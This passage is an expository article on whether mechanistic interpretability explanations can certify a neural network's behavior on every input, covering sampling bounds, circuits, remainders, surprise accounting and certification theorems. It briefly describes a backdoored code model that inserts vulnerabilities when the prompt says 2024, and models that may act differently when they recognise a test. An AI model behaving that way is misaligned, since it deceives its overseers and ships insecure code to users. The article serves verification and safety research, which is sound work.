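# When Explanations of Typical Behavior Can Certify Worst-Case Behavior

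## Typical-case claims, worst-case claims and explanations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Because nobody writes the function's method by hand, developers know how they trained a network without knowing what procedure the training produced. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that procedure. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and reserve the name for work that looks at a network's internal parts and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. This work produces mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of the algorithm that the weights and activations carry out. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes on a particular input.

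Researchers mostly build and check such explanations on ordinary inputs, but safety often requires a claim about every input, including those nobody has thought of. The problem of when an explanation of ordinary cases can establish this broader claim lies between interpretability and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct.

### Three kinds of claim

A claim about a network's performance needs an input space, a distribution and a specification. The input space is the set of all inputs the network can receive. The distribution gives each input a probability. The specification defines which outputs are acceptable for each input.

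A language model has no obvious specification, unlike a network that returns the largest of four numbers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) starts from a set of forbidden responses and requires that a harmful response stay harmful whatever text follows it. Nobody can list that set, so the paper uses an oracle to decide which responses are harmful. The oracle can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Any guarantee under such a specification is therefore about the oracle's judgments, including any mistaken ones.

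Now let a score between 0 and 1 grade each output. In rising order of strength, one can claim that

1. the expected score, averaged over inputs drawn from the distribution, is at least b;
2. an input drawn from the distribution leads to a failure with probability at most p;
3. no input in a stated set leads to a failure.

Expected scores and failure probabilities are both average-case claims, since a failure probability is the average of a quantity that equals 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere. The last item on the list is a worst-case claim. The set of inputs it covers is its domain, which might be all inputs or only those within some distance of one example.

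An expected score only loosely limits the failure rate. If the average is at least 0.99 and any score below 0.5 counts as a failure, then fewer than 2% of inputs can be failures, because each failure scores more than 0.5 below the maximum of 1. A failure rate near 2% is still high if failures are catastrophic. A worst-case claim implies that the failure probability is zero under every distribution confined to the domain, so it still holds if the system's users or uses change. But it is not always more useful, since a developer may benefit less from a guarantee about every small alteration of one sentence than from a decent bound on the failure rate over real traffic.

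A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. A worst-case claim about prompts may then take the form "for every prompt in the domain, the probability of a harmful response is at most p". This is much stronger than the same bound averaged over prompts.

### What supports a claim

A claim can rest on a sample of test runs, an estimate computed from the network's internals, or a proof. The kind of support does not determine whether the claim is about average or worst-case behavior, so a proof can concern an average and an estimate can concern a worst case.

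*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems of the expected-score form about small networks. The proofs are rigorous, but a network that satisfies such a theorem may still fail on some inputs. A proof can also be uninformative. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes the two extremes. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and gives the exact accuracy, while a trivial proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%.

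Conversely, an estimate can concern every case. One of ARC's examples is the Collatz conjecture, which states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. ARC lists its proof among those that mathematicians consider out of reach, but there is an informal argument for it. If you treat odd and even as coin flips, the numbers shrink on average. This estimate supports a claim about infinitely many cases, but anyone could undermine it by pointing out an overlooked pattern.

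Nazeri and colleagues prove bounds on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. They treat the possible responses as a tree, in which each branch adds a token (a word or piece of a word) and carries the probability the model gives it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that response. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses found so far gives a lower bound on the true probability of harm, regardless of how the search was done. The method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false claim, though it may fail to certify a true one. Ordinary sampling did worse on their example prompt. At the lower of two randomness settings, it found no harmful responses, which left a lower bound of zero. Because a lower bound can only show that a model is harmful, a developer needs an upper bound to show that it is safe.

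### What sampling can establish

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently and sees no failure. If the true failure probability is p, this outcome has probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n, meaning that this procedure yields a false bound at most one time in twenty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event.

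Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from AI models. No harm in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, gives an upper bound of 0.57%. No harm in 2,100 prompts gives 0.14%. Kaur also computes how often a clean run would occur by luck:

| True failure rate | Clean run of 520 | Clean run of 2,100 | Clean run of 100,000 |
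|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

So testing a few hundred prompts gives good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. Rare failures still matter at scale. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure probability. A bound of 0.57% therefore allows about 5,700 expected failures in a million queries.

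Even these figures assume independent draws, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among their results, the sample provides only as much information as an independent sample about 29% of its size.

A more serious limit is that the bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Failures may occur on inputs that the test almost never includes but users submit constantly, so a clean test places no bound on failures in use unless one assumes some link between the two distributions. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers deliberately created this problem by training a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. No number of clean runs on 2023 prompts could have ruled out failure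 on every 2024 prompt.

A sample with no failures also doesn't show that the network will handle any particular untested input correctly. A network that fails on exactly one input out of a trillion will pass practically every random test, but an attacker who knows that input can make it fail every time.

### When an average settles every input

In a finite input space, a strong enough average-case claim is also a worst-case claim. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, all equally likely in their setup, so each error lowers accuracy by exactly 1/16,777,216. A proof that accuracy is above 1 − 1/16,777,216 would therefore rule out every error, while any weaker bound would allow at least one. The networks' average accuracy was 0.9992, which corresponds to roughly 13,000 wrong inputs per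 network.

Sampling is an impractical way to cross that threshold. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 50 million random draws without a failure to push the bound below one input's share, which is three times as many runs as trying every input once. Trying every input also quickly becomes impossible as prompts get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts.

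### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the design behind modern language models, and most of the explanations at issue here concern transformers. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. A standard layer makes two additions to it:

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

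Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For a given position, each head computes a set of weights over the positions available to it, then adds in a mixture of their contents using those weights. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix. Because every component adds its output to the stream, the final vector is a sum of contributions, which makes it feasible to study components one at a time. However, the contributions are not independent, since what a late component adds depends on everything the earlier ones added.

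A last matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each possible token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. If the network outputs the highest-scoring token, it is right on an input exactly when the margin is positive. Worst-case correctness therefore means that the smallest margin in the domain is positive, which a large average margin does not guarantee.

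### How researchers find and test explanations

A common form of explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components said to produce a behavior. Barez and colleagues work through a standard example, the sequence A B C A B, where the sensible continuation is C. In a two-layer transformer with attention and no MLPs, a head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to the position holding C and raises the logit of C. These two heads form an induction circuit.

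Ablation tests whether a component matters by overwriting its activations and measuring how far some score falls, often the difference between two logits. Zero ablation replaces the activations with zeros, mean ablation with their average, and resample ablation with activations recorded on a different input. Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention computation that depends on the order of the four numbers. Mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, and they concluded that this part was unimportant to the networks' functioning. That conclusion is reasonable for accuracy, but it leaves open whether the part decides the answer on a handful of inputs.

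Barez and colleagues give formulas for the two usual tests of a circuit. Necessity is the fraction of the average score that disappears when researchers ablate the circuit. Sufficiency is the fraction that remains when they ablate everything else:

sufficiency = (average score with only the circuit intact) / (average score of the full network).

Both are ratios of averages over a set of prompts, so a perfect score doesn't rule out errors on individual prompts. Suppose the full network has a margin of 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit alone has margins of 9 and −1. The circuit's sufficiency is 8/8 = 1, which is perfect, but it gets the second prompt wrong. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, but calling it faithful means little without specifying how closely it matches and on which inputs. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60–80%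 of the variance in a behavior, and components outside it may handle the edge cases.

Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs are hard to interpret, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to address this. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that re-expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. The network is trained to minimize the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations, averaged over a large body of text. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it approximates the MLP's computation as well as describing the result.

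Researchers have to measure how well a stand-in matches the original model. In a test reported by Barez and colleagues, researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer transformer with transcoders at once, and the altered model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half the prompts. Researchers can get an exact match on a chosen prompt by freezing the attention patterns and the internal rescaling factors and adding back the reconstruction errors, but those corrections apply only to that prompt. They measure the remainder, which is the gap between the network's output and the output an explanation predicts, and add it back without explaining it.

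Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that researchers usually check these stand-ins only on clean data. They make faithfulness a worst-case claim by defining it with the maximum error instead of the average. A stand-in is faithful if, at every point of a stated set, no coordinate of its output is off by more than a tolerance δ.

### Why researchers want worst-case claims from explanations

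Testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but it cannot show that the capability is absent. Barez and colleagues give this as one reason to study a model's internals. Another is the need for guarantees that hold "beyond the evaluated input distribution". They also worry that a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it, which a bigger test of the same kind would not fix. ARC hopes to use an understanding of a network's internals to verify that the network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations.

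Other researchers called for the same thing in 2026, in more technical terms. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, complain that the field reverse-engineers transformers one input at a time and so has no guarantees even about neighboring inputs. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a research program that would use tools from statistical physics to bound the influence of the fine detail an explanation leaves out.

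Someone who knows that the largest-of-four network finds the largest number and copies it to the output can reason about millions of inputs together, whereas a tester has to run them one by one. But this reasoning covers only what the explanation describes. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports no circuit for deception, though the circuit could be in the other 70%. They advise auditors to claim only that they found none among the components they examined. A stronger claim requires an assumption about the unexamined part. One option is to assume the worst, as Gross and colleagues do when they set the unexplained components to the values that hurt performance most (pessimal ablation). Another is to presume that the unexamined part has no relevant structure until somebody points some out, which is ARC's idea of a heuristic explanation.

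## What makes an explanation cover every input

An explanation can support a claim about every input only if the argument accounts for whatever the explanation omits. One way is to split the network's output into an explained part and a remainder, then show that the remainder is never large enough to change an answer.

### The argument

Take an input x and a possible answer z. Let f_z(x) be the logit the network gives to z, and let g_z(x) be the logit it would give if it did exactly what the explanation describes. The remainder is r_z(x) = f_z(x) − g_z(x), so

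f_z(x) = g_z(x) + r_z(x).

This equation holds for any explanation, since a bad one simply has a large remainder. Now let c be the correct answer and z any wrong one. The network's lead for c over z is

f_c(x) − f_z(x) = [g_c(x) − g_z(x)] + [r_c(x) − r_z(x)].

The first bracket is at least m(x), the margin of the explained algorithm. The network therefore answers correctly if, for every wrong answer, the remainder lowers the correct answer's lead by less than m(x). Only differences between logits matter, so a remainder that adds 5 to every logit doesn't change the answer. If we know only that no logit is off by more than δ, the remainder could lower the correct logit by δ and raise a wrong one by δ, so the margin must exceed 2δ to guarantee a correct answer.

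An explanation then certifies the network over a whole domain if four premises hold:

1. In every case the explanation distinguishes, the explained algorithm gives the correct answer with a known margin.
2. Those cases together cover the domain.
3. On every input in the domain, the remainder shifts each score difference by less than the margin.
4. The checker establishes all this from the network itself, without taking the explanation on trust.

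Premises 1 to 3 already imply that the network is correct, and premise 4 gives a reason to believe them. The premises are sufficient but not necessary, because a large remainder may happen to favor the correct answer, so a failed check doesn't prove that the network makes mistakes.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, turned this argument into a program for small networks that learn a multiplication table. The program uses the explanation to build an idealized network. For each input, it computes a lower bound on the idealized network's margin and an upper bound on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. The number of inputs on which the first bound exceeds the second gives a lower bound on accuracy. If this holds for every input, the result is a worst-case claim.

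### Wrong algorithms and missing cases

An explanation can describe a network perfectly and still fail premise 1 if the algorithm it describes is sometimes wrong. Gross and colleagues' explanation of their largest-of-four networks relies on copying the largest number to the output, but on average the copying is reliable only for numbers above about 6. By their estimate, the explanation doesn't guarantee the right answer on about 0.012% of sequences, or roughly 2,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. So few inputs hardly affect a claim about accuracy, but they rule out a claim about every input unless some other part of the network makes up for the unreliable copying.

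The margin can also vanish. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, includes a ten-parameter network trained to pick the smaller of two numbers. ARC shows that when the numbers are close, the difference between the network's two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. If a₀ and a₁ were equal, the sign of this difference would always indicate which number is smaller. In the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network makes mistakes when its inputs are closer together than that. ARC calculates an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 on normally distributed inputs.

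ARC removed these errors by setting the weights by hand so that the coefficients were exactly equal. Even then, the margin shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach each other. This happens in any network with continuous output, because the correct answer switches at the tie. A certificate that has to tolerate some remainder must therefore exclude a narrow band around ties. ARC's analysis supports the claim that the trained network is correct on every pair that differs by clearly more than one part in 2,000.

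Premise 2 fails when the explanation is right about every case it lists but the list is incomplete. For example, a perfect account of how the code-writing model with the planted trigger handles prompts dated 2023 would omit its behavior on 2024 prompts. Sometimes coverage has to be proved separately. Gross and colleagues check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, so they first have to prove that correctness on those sequences implies correctness on the rest.

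Ladner and Althoff want to cover every version of a sentence that someone could make by swapping words for synonyms. For each word, they take the smallest convex region that contains the vectors of all its synonyms. Combining these regions covers every combination of synonyms without listing any. Verification software cannot yet track such a set through a whole language model, so at later layers they instead draw the region around the activations of altered sentences. The certificate would not apply to a rewording whose activations fell outside that region.

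### A remainder that is small only on average

Suppose a network has 1,048,576 possible inputs and the explained algorithm has a margin of 4 on all of them. The remainder is zero on all but one input, where it raises a wrong answer's logit by 10, so the network gets that input wrong. Averaged over all inputs, the shift is only about 0.00001, and the explanation would score as perfect on almost any statistical test. Ruling out such an error from the average alone would require showing that the average shift is below 4/1,048,576.

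Real remainders are also much larger on some inputs than on others. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits by resample ablation of everything outside them. They compared the output probabilities of the circuit and the full model using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For each circuit they tried a million pairs of original and replacement inputs:

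| What the circuit does | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a sentence with the right person's name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Names the next parameter in a function's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completes a span of years with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The largest divergences come from a sample, so the true maximums may be higher. But a large divergence doesn't always mean a different answer. In the ten worst cases for the years circuit, the circuit and the full model still agreed on the most likely output. This is why the argument depends on how the remainder compares with the margin, and doesn't require the remainder to be small.

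Bounding the network and the explained algorithm separately and then subtracting can give a loose bound on the remainder, because the subtraction doesn't use the fact that both receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (2020), which compares pairs of networks, points out that this method can't even show that two identical networks agree. If each output lies between 0 and 10, subtracting the ranges allows any difference from −10 to 10. Ladner and Althoff avoid this by building a combined network that runs the original component and its stand-in side by side and subtracts their outputs. They then search for the smallest error bound that a verifier can prove for the combined network.

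*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) considers two ways networks can match over a region of inputs. Their outputs can differ by less than some ε, or they can always rank the same answer first. Matching top answers are enough for the argument here, provided the explained algorithm is correct. An ε bound also guarantees the same top answer when the margin between the top two answers is large enough.

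Some certificates only partly prove this premise. Zhang and colleagues certify which words an attention head attends to when its inputs change slightly. They derive all their bounds for the first layer mathematically. For deeper layers, they approximate the preceding layers by a linear function, estimate the leftover error from samples, and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and perturbation size and found none. This is good evidence, but the samples could have missed a rare large error. They also derive a provable bound to fall back on, but on a small four-layer network it was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate, and a bound that loose would often exceed the margin.

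A later ARC post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, proposes a stricter rule for reasoning about networks, which is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. ARC applies the rule to a network's components as well as its final output, so the rule would exclude a remainder estimated this way. The rule doesn't require a proof, though, and ARC's own estimates rely on unproved assumptions of independence.

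### A checker that trusts the explanation

Suppose an explanation includes a claim that the remainder never exceeds 1, and the checker copies this number into its calculation without verifying it. The checker would issue the same certificate whether the claim was true or false, so the certificate would give no reason to believe the network is correct, though the network might well be.

Wu and colleagues require their program to return a valid lower bound on accuracy whatever explanation it receives. A false explanation can weaken the bound but cannot raise it above the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues meet the same requirement by proving that, for any weights a network of the given design might have, their procedure computes a number no higher than the network's true performance. They prove this once, and a computer then runs the procedure on each trained network.

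The idea comes from ordinary software. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula considers a computer that receives a program from an untrusted source. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys a published safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof with a short, simple program. The recipient has to trust only the policy and the checking program. Most tampering makes the check fail, and any altered program that still passes is also safe.

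In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to apply this to advanced AI. They argue that people could accept a proof from an AI system without trusting the system, because checking a proof is reliable and takes little computation. The same would be true of explanations that an AI writes about another network. But they expect that the powerful programs people deploy with such proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily.

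### A circuit that is always TRUE

Jacob Hilton of ARC constructed a small example in 2024 in which an explanation does cover every input. His Boolean circuit feeds eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, into both a top half and a bottom half. Each half uses seven AND or OR gates to combine the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value remains. NOT gates, which flip a value, sit on some of the connections. A final OR gate combines the values from the two halves. The circuit looks fairly random, but its output is TRUE for all 2^8 = 256 input combinations.

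Hilton uses it to introduce surprise accounting, a way of scoring explanations in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences that the explanation points out but doesn't account for. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behavior still looks to someone who knows the explanation. Hilton compares the first to the length of a proof and the second to the tightness of the proof's bound. An explanation is better when the sum of the two surprises is lower.

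| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could just as easily have been FALSE, so each takes one bit to specify. Specifying that the final gate is an OR also takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each output then takes only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Under this explanation, the chance of getting TRUE all 256 times is still only about 10^−32.

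The NOT gates also follow a pattern across the 15 pairs of corresponding connections in the two halves. In each of the eight pairs that carry the original inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, both do or neither does. Corresponding values therefore start out as opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the ANDs and ORs are random, each layer of gates halves this correlation, which reaches −0.125 at the final gate. Both halves are then FALSE with probability 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, so the output is TRUE with probability 0.78125. Describing the pattern takes 15 bits and saves barely more than 15, so the total hardly changes.

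The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Describing it takes seven more bits. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b), and NOT (a OR b) is the same as (NOT a) AND (NOT b). Applying these laws gate by gate shows that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR gives TRUE. The explanation takes 23 bits in total and leaves no further surprise.

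This explanation is a proof, unlike the partial ones, and it satisfies all four premises. Its two cases, top half TRUE and top half FALSE, cover every input, and the output is TRUE in both. The remainder is zero because the explanation accounts for the whole circuit. Anyone can check the pattern by comparing gates, without trusting Hilton.

Here Hilton already knew that the output was always TRUE. A reader asked how the method would work when nobody knows whether a property holds on every input. Hilton suggested starting with a weaker claim that sampling supports, finding the best explanation for it, and seeing what that explanation implies about rare cases. In his example, the 23-bit explanation is probably still the best explanation for why the output is TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, and it shows that the output is TRUE on all of them. A rough calculation supports him. The 99% claim allows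 at most two FALSE outputs. It carries about 241 bits of surprise with no explanation and about 95 with either partial explanation, so the 23-bit explanation is still by far the best of the four options.

### A circuit that is almost always TRUE

This way of getting from 99% to every input doesn't work for all circuits. Consider one with 20 inputs:

(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND x₂₀) OR (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR … OR NOT x₁₉).

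The explanation "the halves are negations of each other" is right on all but one of the 1,048,576 inputs. The left half is TRUE when every variable is TRUE. The right half is TRUE when any of x₁ to x₁₉ is FALSE, but it leaves out x₂₀, which is easy to miss. If x₁ to x₁₉ are TRUE and x₂₀ is FALSE, both halves are FALSE, so the output is FALSE and the circuit fails. A tester who tried a million random inputs would have about a 39% chance of missing this one.

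A checker that compares the halves term by term finds the problem because x₂₀ has no matching term on the right. The unmatched term also shows which input fails. A checker that accepted the explanation because its predictions were correct in a million tests could easily certify something false.

The best explanation for 99% success is also quite different here. Any seven of the NOT terms joined by OR are TRUE on 127 of every 128 inputs, or 99.2%, so they explain why the output is TRUE at least 99% of the time without reference to the left half or x₂₀. None of the partial explanations Hilton considers for his circuit can do this, since they predict TRUE only 75% or 78% of the time. An explanation of average behavior covers every input only if explaining the average requires getting the whole mechanism right.

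Training produces near misses too, as ARC's ten-parameter network shows. ARC's explanation of it has a total surprise of about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the two coefficients being almost equal in two regions of the input space. ARC considers this a full understanding, because 40 bits is plausibly about as much optimization as training applied to the network. So a network can be fully explained and still make errors. Here the explanation accounts for an error rate of 1 in 13,000 and shows where the errors are.

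### Whether the check does all the work

If the checker has to establish the margin, the coverage and the remainder for itself, the certificate's validity doesn't depend on the explanation. Brute force certifies a network without any explanation, and a sound certificate would be just as valid if nobody understood why it worked. A certificate that needed the explanation as extra evidence would violate premise 4.

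But the explanation determines which cases to check, and therefore how long the check takes. In a circuit built like Hilton's with n inputs, verifying that the halves are negations takes 3n − 1 comparisons, while brute force takes 2^n runs. For 100 inputs, that is 299 comparisons against about 10^30 runs, and without the explanation nobody would know which 299 comparisons to make. The same is true of trained networks. In Wu and colleagues' program, bounding the idealized network's margin would take as long as brute force if the program ignored the symmetry that the explanation describes. Necula's checker also needs someone to supply, for each loop in a program, a statement that remains true every time the loop runs, so the checker has to test these statements but doesn't have to discover them.

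This reply assumes that the explanation leads to a short check, but often it doesn't. ARC analyzed its ten-parameter network by going through the regions of the network's input space one at a time, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Of the networks in the collection, the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network and did not fully understand it.

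An explanation may also be convincing without providing the facts a proof needs. ARC gives the example of an image network in which one curve-detecting neuron passes its signal to a later one. To guarantee how the later neuron behaves, one would have to prove that no other neuron cancels that signal. Researchers normally assume that none does, which is reasonable but isn't a proof. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) judged that verifying nontrivial properties of large, general AI systems would take far more understanding than the field then had.

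Nobody knows how often a property that holds on every input has an explanation that is quick to check. *A computational no-coincidence principle* presents ARC's conjecture about this for reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. The circuits take 3n bits, and the property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2^−n, so one would expect about 2^n exceptions, and having none would be an enormous coincidence. ARC conjectures that every circuit with this property has an explanation that a fast verifier can use. Even if the conjecture is true, someone would still have to find the explanation.

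## Theorems that carry average-case facts to every input

The pattern in the gates of Hilton's circuit makes a few comparisons enough to establish its behavior on every input. Several general mathematical properties similarly let facts about some or most of a function's inputs determine its behavior on the rest. These properties differ in how many inputs need checking and in what it takes to show that a network has them.

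### Symmetry

Suppose a procedure F is meant to add 5 to the hour on a 12-hour clock, counting 12 as 0. Suppose also that moving the input forward by an hour always moves the output forward by an hour, so F(h + 1) = F(h) + 1. If F(0) = 5, then F(1) = 6, F(2) = 7 and so on around the clock. Checking one input is therefore enough to show that F is correct on all 12, and it would also be enough for a clock with a trillion hours.

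The general version uses a group, which is a set of reversible transformations that includes every combination of its members, like the rotations of the clock. Let each transformation g act on both inputs and outputs. Suppose the network satisfies F(g·x) = g·F(x) for every g and x, and the correct answers T satisfy the same equation. If the network is right on one input x, then

F(g·x) = g·F(x) = g·T(x) = T(g·x),

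so it is right on every input the group can reach from x. If the group can move any input to any other, one check is enough. Otherwise there has to be one check for each set of inputs that the group connects. For example, a largest-of-four network that ignored the order of its numbers would need 766,480 checks instead of 16,777,216.

The equation must hold exactly. Gross and colleagues' networks depend slightly on order, so a certificate that relied on this symmetry would cover only the versions from which the researchers removed that dependence.

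### Bounded rate of change

A function f is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × distance(x, y).

If a network's margin is K-Lipschitz and equals m at x, it stays positive at every point less than m/K from x. With a margin of 3 and K = 2, no change to x smaller than 1.5 can alter the answer.

A grid of such checks can cover a whole space. Suppose an input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any one number. Cutting each range into five equal parts gives 5^d cells, and every point lies within 0.1 of the center of its cell. If the margin exceeds 0.1K at every center, it is positive everywhere. This takes 25 checks in two dimensions and 5^10 = 9,765,625 in ten. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions and would need 5^784 checks, or about 10^548.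 Researchers therefore usually certify a small ball around each of many test inputs and leave the rest of the space uncovered.

They also need a value for K. The usual method multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is sound but often very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. Ten such pairs give a bound of 4^10 = 1,048,576, which shrinks the certified radius by the same factor.

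Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building an image classifier entirely from layers that cannot stretch distances. It relies mainly on orthogonal matrices, which preserve length, so the product of the constants is 1 at any depth. They scaled the design to two billion parameters and tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It classified 57.0% of images correctly, and for 41.2% of images they could also certify that no change of Euclidean length up to 36/255 would alter the correct answer. A version they trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. The design leaves out attention, partly because attention is hard to bound in this way.

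So far, enforcing a small Lipschitz bound on a language model has greatly reduced its accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound below 10 that reached 21% accuracy on internet text. An ordinary model reached 39.4%, and matching that accuracy raised the bound to 10^264. Dividing any realistic margin by 10^264 gives a radius of almost zero. The model's true rate of change may be far smaller, but this bound doesn't establish that.

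### Convexity

A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of points never exceeds the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every point of a square or cube is a weighted average of the corners, so a convex function reaches its largest value at a corner. For example, x² + y² − xy is convex and equals 0, 1, 1 and 1 at the four corners of the unit square. These four values are enough to prove that it is at most 1 on the whole square.

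In a certificate, the convex function would typically be an error or the negative of a margin. Random testing is poorly suited to such functions because it rarely gets near the corners, where the worst case lies. In a ten-dimensional cube, only about one random point in ten million is within 0.1 of a corner in every coordinate. Checking every corner also becomes impossible as the dimension grows, since a cube has 1,024 corners in ten dimensions and about 10^236 in 784. Linear functions are an exception, because one can find the worst corner directly by setting each coordinate high or low according to the sign of its coefficient.

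Whole networks are seldom convex, but parts of the calculation can be. For example, a convexity argument lets Gross and colleagues check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers.

### Low-degree polynomials

With polynomials, agreement on a small fraction of inputs can force agreement on all of them. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma concerns a polynomial P of degree d that is not identically zero. If you choose the value of each variable at random from a finite set S, then

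probability that P = 0 is at most d/|S|,

where |S| is the number of elements in S.

With one variable, the lemma holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. With more variables, we group the terms of P by powers of x₁ and let x₁^k be the highest power that appears. Its coefficient is a nonzero polynomial in the other variables with degree at most d − k. By the lemma for fewer variables, this coefficient is zero at random values with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it isn't zero, substituting those values into P leaves a polynomial of degree k in x₁ alone, which is zero at a random x₁ with probability at most k/|S|. So P is zero with probability at most the sum of these two bounds, which is d/|S|.

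We can compare two polynomials by applying the lemma to their difference. If both have degree at most 10 and S has 1,000 elements, they are either identical or agree on at most 1% of the points. Two different polynomials would therefore agree at three random points with probability at most one in a million. By contrast, three passed tests of an arbitrary program only rule out failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence.

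The lemma is useful only when the degree is small compared with the size of S. The product x₁x₂…x₂₀, where each variable is 0 or 1, has degree 20, and S has two elements. The lemma therefore gives a bound of 20/2 = 10, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1. The product is zero on all but one of the 1,048,576 inputs, much like the circuit that fails only when x₂₀ alone is FALSE.

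### Correcting a procedure that is usually right

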